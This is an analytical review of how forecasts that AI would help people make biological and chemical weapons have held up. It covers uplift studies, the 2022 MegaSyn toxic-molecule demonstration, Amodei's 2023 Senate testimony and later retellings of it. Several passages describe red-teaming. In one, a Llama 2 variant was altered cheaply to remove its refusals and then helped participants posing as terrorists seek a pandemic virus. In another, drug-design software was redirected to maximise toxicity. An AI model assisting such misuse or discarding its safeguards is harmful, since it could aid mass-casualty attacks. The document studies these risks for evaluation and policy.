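# Forecasts that language models would help people make biological and chemical weapons, and how they have held up

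## What uplift means and how it is judged

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and give instructions in ordinary language. Between 2022 and 2024, some researchers, company leaders and officials warned that such models would soon help people without scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early published studies and found that none of those comparing a model with ordinary internet access had shown a clear, statistically significant gain from using the model. In 2025, several leading developers released new models with extra safeguards against this kind of misuse. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they did so because they could no longer rule out that the models could help a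 novice build a weapon, though their tests had not shown this.

People in this dispute often mean different things by "help", so a forecaster who points to the safeguards and a sceptic who points to the studies may both have their facts right.

### What a claim of uplift has to specify

*Uplift* is how much better a person can do a task with an AI model than with a stated baseline, such as internet access alone. *Marginal risk* is the risk of real-world harm that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues split the assessment of marginal risk into six steps in 2024. A model could give a person a lot of uplift on a task and add almost no marginal risk, if that task was never the obstacle for attackers.

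In practice, the word is used more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, whereas the UK government's AI safety institute means the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. The developer Anthropic uses the word for weapons risks without a methodological definition. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no people. The word also implies that AI helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people who run such studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that people do no better with AI.

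A testable claim about uplift specifies who gets the help, with what task, from which model, against what baseline, and how much it improves their results. Readers most easily overlook the baseline. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, harmless experiment that shows why the baseline matters. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and none had ever worked in a biology laboratory. The task, a common one in biological research, was to get a laboratory bacterium to produce the precursor of insulin, over about three days. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. This was a threefold improvement,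 or 40 percentage points.

The measured uplift depends on the baseline. The researchers let the people who had failed try again after brief guidance from an expert, and reported final totals of four of five with the model and three of five without. (Their account of the second attempts adds only one success to the internet group, which would make two of five.) Novices with the model were three times as likely to succeed on their first try as people with the internet were on theirs. But they did only about as well as, or slightly better than, people with the internet who were allowed a second try after expert guidance. Ten people are far too few to establish either result, as the researchers acknowledge. It also isn't obvious which comparison is right for a real attacker, who may have months to spare and nobody to ask.

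The choice of comparison also matters in larger studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison with experts using only the internet, the novices with models scored higher. Yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

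The internet-only baseline is also becoming harder to maintain. Search engines now build AI into their results, and participants in the control group can use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report benchmark tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities, lists both problems among the difficulties with human uplift studies. Letting the control group use whatever tools are normal that year creates a different distortion, which one of Paskov's interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem. Each new model looks like a small improvement over the last, while what people can do with AI keeps increasing.

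Results also depend on which model is tested. The Los Alamos team first tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech, and it kept directing volunteers to a red button that the equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to go away with o1. Developers also change models and their safety filters without announcing it, so a three-month study may test two different products. A model that refuses dangerous questions will give less help than the same model with its safeguards off, which matters a lot if the worry is that someone will get around the safeguards.

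Researchers need a rule for how large a gain counts as uplift, preferably one they set before seeing the results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) require "material uplift", a gain that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Developers tie such rules to capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards.

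### Novices and experts

A novice is roughly someone without specialist training in the relevant science, but each study defines the term differently. For biology, Gupta and colleagues require at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and exclude anyone with a completed degree in the field. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, of whom four fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. The Los Alamos volunteers had no laboratory experience, though people who work at a national laboratory are not typical of the public. Novices also differ in their skill with AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one today but a lot after six months of practice.

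Most of the warnings concerned novices, because there are so many of them. Help for experts is a worry for a different reason, which is that they start much closer to the goal. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the institute GovAI, imagines a future AI system good enough to coach people through laboratory work and guesses how it would change the share of people who could make a virus. The share doubles from about 20 to 40 per cent among holders of doctorates in laboratory biology. It rises from about 1 to 11 per cent among science and engineering graduates, and from about 0.1 to 1 per cent among everyone else. The experts gain the most in percentage points but the least as a multiple. Righetti counts only about 150,000 of them, against some 20 million graduates and 200 million others, so a smaller percentage-point gain among the less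 trained can add far more people who are able to make a virus. Whether it also adds more dangerous people depends on who would want to try. Bengio and colleagues say that which group gains most is still an open question.

### Language models, design tools and two kinds of weapon

The dispute also covers other AI systems. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished language models from *biological design tools*, which are specialised models that learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and help scientists design new proteins or other biological agents. Language models explain, instruct and troubleshoot, so they would mainly give more people access to existing capabilities. Design tools need skilled users and would mainly increase the worst harm that an already capable group could do. A forecast about one is weak evidence about the other,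 because language models could well help novices less than expected while design tools advance quickly in expert hands, or the reverse.

Sandbrink expected language models to give ordinary users a way to operate the specialised tools, and by 2026 this was under way. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents, systems that carry out chains of steps on their own, that can already operate biological tools in response to plain-language requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry consortium, warns that the combination may have capabilities that testing either part alone would not reveal. Most of the forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of the studies with human participants, concern language models.

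Biological and chemical weapons also need separate treatment, though officials and companies often mention them together. Unlike chemical agents, some biological agents can multiply and spread from person to person, so the harm may far outgrow the original release, which is why Sandbrink thought the biological risk might exceed the chemical one. Evaluators have given chemical risks less attention, according to Bengio and colleagues, so there is less evidence about them. Results in one domain also do not carry over to another. When Gupta and colleagues tested a model across all four CBRN domains before its release, they confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one.

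### From intention to harm

To carry out an attack, someone has to form the intention, settle on an idea, find the information, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, and release it without being stopped. Peppin and colleagues criticize the early studies of language models for looking almost entirely at information and planning, which come near the start.

If an attack needs every stage to succeed, its overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the ones before. Doubling the chance at one stage doubles the overall chance, but an overall chance that was tiny remains tiny, and help with a stage that was already easy changes hardly anything. The effect of help therefore depends heavily on which stages are hard. One possible source of difficulty is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people usually learn by doing laboratory work and not by reading.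 Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel for using a pipette, and he expected AI assistants to have little effect on it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that a person could put into words but nobody has bothered to write down. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread among people with different specialities. He thought AI assistants might well supply the last two.

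### Why researchers test something else

Nobody can properly run the most direct test of uplift, which would be to give people a model and see whether they can make a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibit the development and production of such weapons, and Bengio and colleagues note that even studying AI assistance, or publishing the study, could inadvertently break these treaties or national security laws. Publishing may also give useful information to someone who would misuse it. A full test would also be unethical, and *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says this of tests by developers in particular.

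Researchers therefore use *proxy tasks*, harmless tasks that need skills similar to those of a dangerous one, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Romero-Severson and colleagues say a proxy task should above all be safe. It should also be difficult enough that people without AI mostly fail, representative of what some plausible attacker would do, divisible into segments, and objectively scored. In their own study, too many people completed the task with the internet alone, and a test that easy can miss real uplift.

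The participants are also stand-ins, since students and paid volunteers do not have a terrorist's motives, patience or fear of arrest. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that biological variability and tacit knowledge make credible baselines hard to set. A study can also test only one or a few routes to a goal, so finding no uplift on those routes does not rule it out on others. These limits can make a study overstate or understate the risk, because a proxy may be easier than the real task and a volunteer may try less hard than an attacker would.

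### Four things a forecast might mean

The claim that AI will soon help people make biological weapons can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Uplift may mean only that a model scores higher on tests of relevant knowledge. Developers check this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that they can rerun on each new model. A December 2024 taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum separates these tests of the model from controlled studies, which measure what people can do with it. By this measure of knowledge, the forecasts have done well. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading models matched or exceeded experts on many of the relevant benchmarks.

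Uplift can also mean that a person plans better. To measure this, researchers have participants write a plan or laboratory protocol, with or without a model, and ask experts to grade it. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for one sensitive procedure as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between help in writing a plan from scratch and help in improving an existing one. In their study, graders sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, even in domains where the plans showed no confirmed material uplift over those of people with a search engine.

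In a stronger sense, uplift means that a person performs better in a laboratory, which Romero-Severson and colleagues call "real uplift". High benchmark scores do not guarantee it. In a trial by Hong and colleagues using models from mid-2025, 5.2 per cent of the novices with models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet only, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did get further through many of the intermediate steps.

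The public mostly heard that an attack becomes more likely, which no trial can measure. Righetti tries to calculate this for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. The calculation multiplies the number of people of a given type by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that the attempt grows into an epidemic. Multiplying the result by a sixth number, the likely deaths, gives the expected harm. Righetti estimates that if a model enabled another 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work, and also helped them make satisfactory plans, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, assuming nobody took countermeasures. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median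 rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Righetti's 90 per cent ranges are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI system and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. A better laboratory trial would reduce only part of this uncertainty, because estimates of how many people would try, and how many of them the police would catch, must come from other evidence.

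## The 2022 drug-design demonstration and chemical weapons

One of the most widely discussed results in this dispute appeared months before ChatGPT and involved no language model. In March 2022, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, reported that software for designing medicines had proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in less than six hours. (A "dual use" technology can serve both good and harmful ends.) Politicians, campaigners and journalists have since cited the number, often to support claims that the experiment did not test.

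### How the demonstration came about

Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited in 2020 to speak at the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference about how someone might misuse software like its own. The Swiss government set up the conference series, and one of its laboratories hosts it every two years. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes the series as a place for scientists to exchange views with specialists in arms control and international security. Invernizzi worked at the laboratory, and Lentzos studied international security at King's College London.

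The company had never considered the question. Its staff worked on computers and associated security worries with people who handled pathogens or poisons. To have something concrete to present, Ekins and Urbina turned to MegaSyn, their program for inventing new molecules. MegaSyn scores each molecule on its predicted effects in the body, and normally predicted toxicity lowers the score. For this exercise they made it raise the score instead, and left the program running overnight on a 2015 Mac.

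The 40,000 molecules were those that scored within a threshold the team had chosen, so a stricter threshold would have produced fewer. They included several existing chemical warfare agents, which the researchers identified by comparing structures with public databases. Many others were new, and the program predicted that many of these would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

The known agents are the best evidence that the program was producing something meaningful, because they are lethal and the team had not included them in the training data. But the researchers had asked for molecules similar to one of them (without entering its exact structure), so it is less surprising that the program found that agent and its relatives. Finding them also doesn't show how accurate the predictions were for the new molecules. When the program predicted that a molecule was more toxic than every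 known agent, there was no known agent that toxic to check the prediction against.

Ekins has described the commentary's awkward five-month route to publication. *Science* rejected it. The Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted it, then had the authors remove more details beyond those they had already withheld. The journal accidentally released the piece before telling them. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins later wrote that people had emailed the company to ask for the molecules, and that it would never share them.

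### What the result does and does not establish

The team showed that a computer can quickly, and with few resources, propose many molecules that it predicts to be toxic, using software built to avoid toxicity. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says the demonstration established how easily someone could redirect such a system and how many candidates the search would then yield, but not that any particular candidate was toxic. The review considers the ease of misuse serious enough without proof of toxicity. That seems right, because a company that licenses such software has to worry about who uses it whether or not the first molecules were toxic.

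Nobody on the team made or tested any of the molecules. Ekins called the work "incredibly preliminary" and said they had not looked into whether chemists could make the new ones. In ordinary drug discovery, many promising candidates fail at synthesis or testing. Bengio and colleagues note that the legal limits on weapons research also hamper tests of AI-designed toxins, so outsiders can't easily check the 2022 predictions either, and they will probably remain untested.

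The experiment also had no participants, so it measured no uplift. Two professional molecule designers ran their own program, and nobody compared them with anyone working without it. In an interview with *The Verge*, which Mathew Ingram reposted, Urbina guessed that someone who could write code and knew some machine learning could build a similar system in "a good weekend of work". That would be easy for a programmer, but such a person is not a novice in the sense used in most later forecasts, and the system would give them only a list of molecular structures.

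The result also provides little evidence about chatbots, because MegaSyn proposes molecules but cannot guide anyone through making them. It is the chemical counterpart of a biological design tool.

The authors sometimes claimed more than their experiment showed. It supports their conclusion that "virtual potential toxic molecules" can be designed with little effort, time or computing power. But they also called the exercise a "computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons" and wrote that "a non-human autonomous creator of a deadly chemical weapon is entirely feasible", although they had only designed molecules on a computer. Some of the exaggeration that followed began with these statements.

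### How others have used it

Officials took an interest immediately. By Ekins's account, the FBI called, and the White House heard from the team in March 2022. Over the following months, Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and was invited to present to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

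Some early descriptions of the paper were accurate. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies, which is fair because the result was about drug-discovery software. Sandbrink cited it in 2023 as showing how such a tool could generate blueprints for "plausible novel toxic chemicals". The evidence doesn't support a word much stronger than "plausible".

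Other writers left out that the toxicity was only a prediction. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, introduced a podcast by saying that the model could design thousands of new biochemical weapons as toxic as a notorious nerve agent, or more so. This replaces predicted toxicity with toxicity, and molecules with weapons. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), from a disarmament group, kept the word "possible" but went on to call the output "blueprints". A blueprint normally tells a builder how to make something, and the team had not examined that question. (Sandbrink's use of the same word has this problem too.)

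Rosenzweig (2022), a former deputy assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, made the most developed early policy argument based on the result in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Rosenzweig acknowledged that nobody had made the molecules and that making them "is not trivial", but argued that the purpose of AI is to point drug developers towards compounds they can readily make, that the industry makes such compounds all the time, and that there is no reason to think toxins would be any harder. The argument has some merit, since drug designers do prefer molecules that chemists can make. But pharmaceutical companies have trained staff, proper facilities and willing suppliers, and they still abandon most of their candidates. The argument shows at most that a well-equipped laboratory might succeed with some of the molecules. Rosenzweig also inserted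 the word "new" into the quotation about 40,000 molecules, though the total included known agents, and extended the argument to "catastrophic biological and chemical weapons", though the experiment had no biological part.

In February 2024, *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, went much further. Chaudhry and Klein wrote that MegaSyn had found "40,000 toxins" and that this suggested AI might "democratize the ability to create chemical weapons". They added that AI, in combination with language models, had already substantially lowered the expertise that a weapon requires. A page earlier they had claimed that such systems could generate thousands of novel chemical weapons, though a later passage more carefully calls the new substances "putatively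 toxic". The 2022 result does not support the claims about access, because it involved no inexperienced users, no production and no language model. The claim about combining the two kinds of AI therefore needs separate evidence. The institute's recommendation that evaluators check general-purpose models for chemical weapons risks is still reasonable, because that evidence is lacking and worth looking for.

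A year later two US senators used the study to support a bill that would require the health secretary to plan for the misuse of AI in developing biological or chemical weapons. The press release, the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), dates the paper to 2019 and reports that AI designed compounds "that were highly toxic". It also cites a classroom exercise with chatbots, and concludes that AI could help develop both kinds of weapon. That conclusion is modest, and a plan for public health emergencies hardly depends on whether the molecules would have worked. But a legislator who read only the release would think that the compounds had been tested, which they had not.

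By September 2026 the number had appeared in a headline about biological weapons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese edition of an English article, is titled, roughly, "the day AI gives birth to bioweapons", followed by "the shock of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours". These were small molecules and could not have infected anyone. The original English headline did not mention the molecules.

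### The objection that the world already has enough poisons

Chemists and weapons scholars objected within weeks. Von Csefalvay (2022) made the fullest objection in *A different shade of grey*. Von Csefalvay agreed that the tools were open to misuse, but denied that this brings anyone closer to an attack. The paper treats the potential for misuse as obvious for years, since anyone in computational drug design knows that a program for minimising toxicity can also maximise it.

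The argument rests partly on the limits of chemical prediction. No model at the time could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical and affordable to make, and a drug that should work in theory often does nothing or has unexpected effects. The argument also rests on what weapon designers need. Toxicity is only one of the properties they look for, and a less toxic substance that people can produce and handle reliably may be preferable to a deadlier one. Most importantly, there is little need for a new agent when the old ones are lethal enough. Brackmann and colleagues note that attackers have used chemical weapons in assassinations and in the Syrian civil war in recent years, and the agents in those cases were decades old.

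The one exception Von Csefalvay allowed was a new chemical that escaped existing controls or detection, which would interest a malicious actor, but the models of 2022 did not help with that. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought that producing so many candidates so fast could still speed up the work of someone trying to make a weapon.

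Ekins replied to critics who asked what the exercise was worth if nobody had made the molecules. He said that rediscovering known agents was enough validation for the team, and also a reason to stop. He added that other companies in the industry are under pressure to make and test whatever their AI proposes, and that some may have no ethical check in place. The data, algorithms and hardware had all become good enough for misuse, and the paper was meant to get people to think about that before something went wrong.

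This reply is more convincing for some actors than for others. A company with its own chemists can make molecules, so the difficulty of production offers little reassurance, and a warning about the company's internal checks makes sense. For a lone novice the objection mostly stands, because a longer list of poisons does not help someone who could not make the ones already on it. A state with a weapons programme could produce a new agent but, if von Csefalvay is right, has little reason to want one.

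The two sides also disagreed about regulation. The 2022 paper proposed waiting lists that would let developers check users' credentials, limits on what outsiders can request from a model, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and more ethics training for students. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation was premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to a weapon. Von Csefalvay feared that it would hamper honest researchers and do little to stop a determined adversary. Ekins seems to have come to share some of these concerns. In the slides for a later talk, he still recommended limiting access to tools and knowledge, but he also asked whether restrictions on AI would serve a broader attack on science, and whether the 2022 work should have been done at all.

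### Where chemical forecasts stand

US officials later issued more general warnings. A Homeland Security report of June 2024 stated that AI may enhance the ability of malign actors to "conceptualize and conduct" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The 2022 result is relevant to conceptualizing such attacks. In October 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, asked the public for information about specialised models. Its *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) says that such models can speed up the discovery of medicines by cutting the time and resources that experiments require.

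The most authoritative recent assessment is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. It concludes that people could misuse AI tools to reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. Like the 2022 demonstration, this conclusion concerns design, but the group also reports changes that weaken the old objection. AI now helps chemists find practical ways to make a molecule, the step that Urbina and colleagues left out. Automated laboratories, some of which can be operated remotely, reduce the need for tacit knowledge. These laboratories are still mostly in advanced research settings, but the group expects them to spread and warns that they could change the signs inspectors use to recognise weapons work. It recommends that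 the OPCW keep monitoring the field and build its own ability to evaluate such systems.

Bengio and colleagues report that developers are also adding language-model chat interfaces that let people without expertise use sophisticated chemical design tools. This is roughly the combination that Chaudhry and Klein asserted in 2024. There is little research on how much difference these interfaces make, and their effect on overall risk is unclear.

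That gap is typical of work on chemical weapons, which evaluators have studied less than biological weapons. Putting contagious agents first may be sensible when effort is scarce, but it leaves the chemical forecasts largely untested. Gupta and colleagues did not confirm material uplift in the chemical domain, but their result covers only one model and concerns written plans, so it cannot settle whether AI would help someone make a chemical agent.

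## What was forecast in 2023 and 2024

Most warnings about language models concerned biology. In the best-remembered one, on 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Judging the forecast requires its exact wording, but Amodei worded it in several slightly different ways.

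### The July 2023 testimony

The most careful version of this forecast is in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply this knowledge, and found that the systems of the day could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". Many more people might then be technically able to mount a large-scale attack.

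The written forecast therefore applied only if safeguards were absent, but the spoken one was less clear about this. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Amodei's opening statement repeats the extrapolation and leaves out the condition. Later in the hearing, Amodei called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than "a substantial risk". When Senator Josh Hawley asked for recommendations at the end, Amodei named the years: "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". Amodei then restated the condition more loosely, warning that without restraints on what AI systems can do, "we're going to have a really bad time".

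The next day Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which describes the study behind the testimony. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning the model without the monitoring that applied to ordinary users. It sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas they examined. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with internet access alone, and do some things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects "likely small today" but worried that the risks might materialise in two to three years, "rather than five or more".

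A model that sped up an attacker's work considerably but left several of the hardest steps unsolved would fulfil the post's forecast but not the testimony's. Anthropic listed a comparison between models and a search engine as a future experiment, so its forecast seems to have rested on experts' judgement of the model's answers rather than a controlled measurement of how much the model helped.

The date came from a trend in computing. Amodei estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Combined, these rates multiply power by about 6 to 20 each year, so the increase could be anywhere from 32-fold over two years at the slow rate to 8,000-fold over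 three years at the fast rate. Even the inputs to this "straightforward extrapolation" were very uncertain, and Amodei did not say in his testimony how much extra computing a model would need to fill in one more missing step. Anthropic had found signs that larger models were more capable in biology, which is much better evidence for the direction of the forecast than for its date.

### How the forecast changed in the retelling

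Most people saw the forecast in a shortened form. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave only the early end of the range, "in as little as two years". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already said there that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less.

Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* changed who would get the help. In its paraphrase, AI could assist "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors". Neither Amodei's written testimony nor the opening statement mentions unskilled people. Both speak of more actors, or a wider range of them. If AI let a hundred thousand biology graduates do what only a few thousand virologists could do before, Amodei's words would have come true and Reuters' version would not. (Another witness,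 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, did say that bad actors would not need strong expertise to exploit openly released systems as these improved, but gave no date for this.)

The difference matters because, as Peppin and colleagues observe, media reports featuring the heads of companies and think tanks influenced public debate and then policy.

Anthropic's own later summary also differed from the original forecast. In October 2024, the company wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that it had warned that leading models "might pose real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains within 2-3 years". This wording covers more kinds of weapon than the central forecast of 2023 and makes a weaker claim about each. In the testimony, Amodei had named chemistry as a concern, but he presented findings only for biology and only suspected that similar misuse was possible in other fields.

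Anthropic wrote that uplift over existing software and internet tools was "still relatively small" but growing rapidly, and that the risks were now "substantially closer". Part of its evidence was a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. On the hardest section, the best model score had risen from 38.8 per cent in November 2023 to 77.3 per cent in September 2024, compared with 81.2 per cent for human experts. These scores are evidence only about knowledge. Anthropic also gave governments eighteen months to regulate, a deadline that passed around April 2026. Whether governments met it does not show whether the forecast of danger was correct.

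### Open model weights

Amodei's condition raises the question of what happens when someone removes the safeguards. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues based a forecast on that question in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (October 2023). A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and alter it, and its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw access.

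The team, some of whom had published a classroom exercise with chatbots that June, recruited 17 people around Boston. They ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a terrorist who openly admits to wanting a historical pandemic virus. The researchers thought this virus had about a 95 per cent chance of failing to spread today. The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights. Meta's own version usually refused openly malicious requests. The other version, which people outside Meta had altered to remove its restrictions, nearly always tried to help.

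No participant collected all the information needed within one to three hours, though one came very close. The researchers then questioned the altered model themselves and found that it could supply every missing item. But unlike a novice, they knew which questions to ask and which answers to ignore. The participants wasted considerable time on facts and references that the models had made up.

The exercise had no group using the internet alone, so it could not measure uplift. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that participants could have found the same information elsewhere, and replied that language models make information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". Sandbrink had similarly argued in June 2023 that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed.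 This is plausible, but the exercise could not test it because the participants had been asked to pretend to be terrorists.

Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good, and added, "Future models will." They expected the release of more capable models to spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. They gave no year, so the forecast cannot be shown wrong by any particular date. Their supporting claims are easier to check. They expected later models to invent fewer facts, and they argued that removing safeguards would remain cheap because altering Llama 2 had cost only about $200. They estimated that renting the computers to train such a model would cost $3 million to $6 million.

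### Warnings from officials and researchers

Other warnings were vaguer. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, gave testimony titled *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023. According to the news outlet NTD, the written testimony listed among the challenges the possible use of AI to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". This claim concerns design and the worst possible harm, so evidence about chatbots and novices is barely relevant to it. At another hearing that April, Matheny said that applying large models to "very capable biological weapons", among other things, "poses grave risks", as quoted in FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). Neither quotation specifies when the danger would arise or who would gain the ability.

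Sandbrink was more specific about mechanisms, but also gave no deadline. He wrote about what models "may" or "could" do without safeguards, and called the risks "still largely speculative". He left open whether the chatbots of 2023 taught dangerous subjects any better than a search engine did, and asked for studies comparing the two. His claims are hard to score as forecasts, but asking for those studies was sensible.

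In February 2024 Chaudhry and Klein, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wrote that language models had already enabled "a much larger set of individuals" to reach potentially hazardous information about pathogens. This is a claim about the present, so it needs a measurement to support it, and it is unclear what "much larger" is being compared with.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, was unusual in defining its probability terms numerically, with "likely" meaning 55 to 75 per cent and "almost certain" meaning 95 to 100 per cent. It accompanied a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which carried a disclaimer that it was not official policy. Annex B stated that AI can be used to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, but gave no probability that anyone would do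 so. It forecast that up to 2025 attackers' dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks. It also forecast that other barriers, such as tacit knowledge and the need for manufacturing equipment, would persist, though these had been falling and AI could make them fall faster.

This forecast has a probability and a date, but it is very easy to satisfy, because supply chains could remain "an impediment" even if AI had made attacks ten times easier. The deadline is also a little unclear, because the assessors refer both to the period "to 2025" and to the next 18 months, which would end in April 2025.

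### The sceptics

The most often quoted sceptical statement comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the US Congress set up. In January 2024 it began releasing short papers to introduce policymakers to AI in biology (NSCEB, 2024). One of them, *Risks of AIxBio* (NSCEB, 2024), states that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon", on the grounds that they add nothing to the information already on the internet, including information on how to do laboratory work.

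The sentence opens with "At this time", and the paper describes itself as a current snapshot. The commission's staff wrote it with input from the commissioners, and it does not necessarily represent the commission's official position. The paper also urges developers to think about safeguards before the models become more sophisticated, which suggests that the staff did not expect the risk to stay the same.

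Three months later, *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that warns against premature regulation, quoted the sentence without its first three words, so that it reads like a general finding about language models. The press had made the same kind of change to Amodei's forecast, but in the opposite direction.

Other sceptical claims were also about the present. In August 2024, Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported that experts from OpenAI, RAND and other institutions thought "today's" language models did not increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, partly because there was too little data to train them. This view is consistent with Amodei's forecast for 2026.

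Amodei said that the models of 2023 could already fill in some steps that nobody could look up, but the commission's staff wrote six months later that models offered nothing beyond what was online. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement, because Anthropic kept its detailed findings private while the commission's paper cites public sources. The two sides were much closer on the size of the effect, which Anthropic called small and the commission's staff called not significant.

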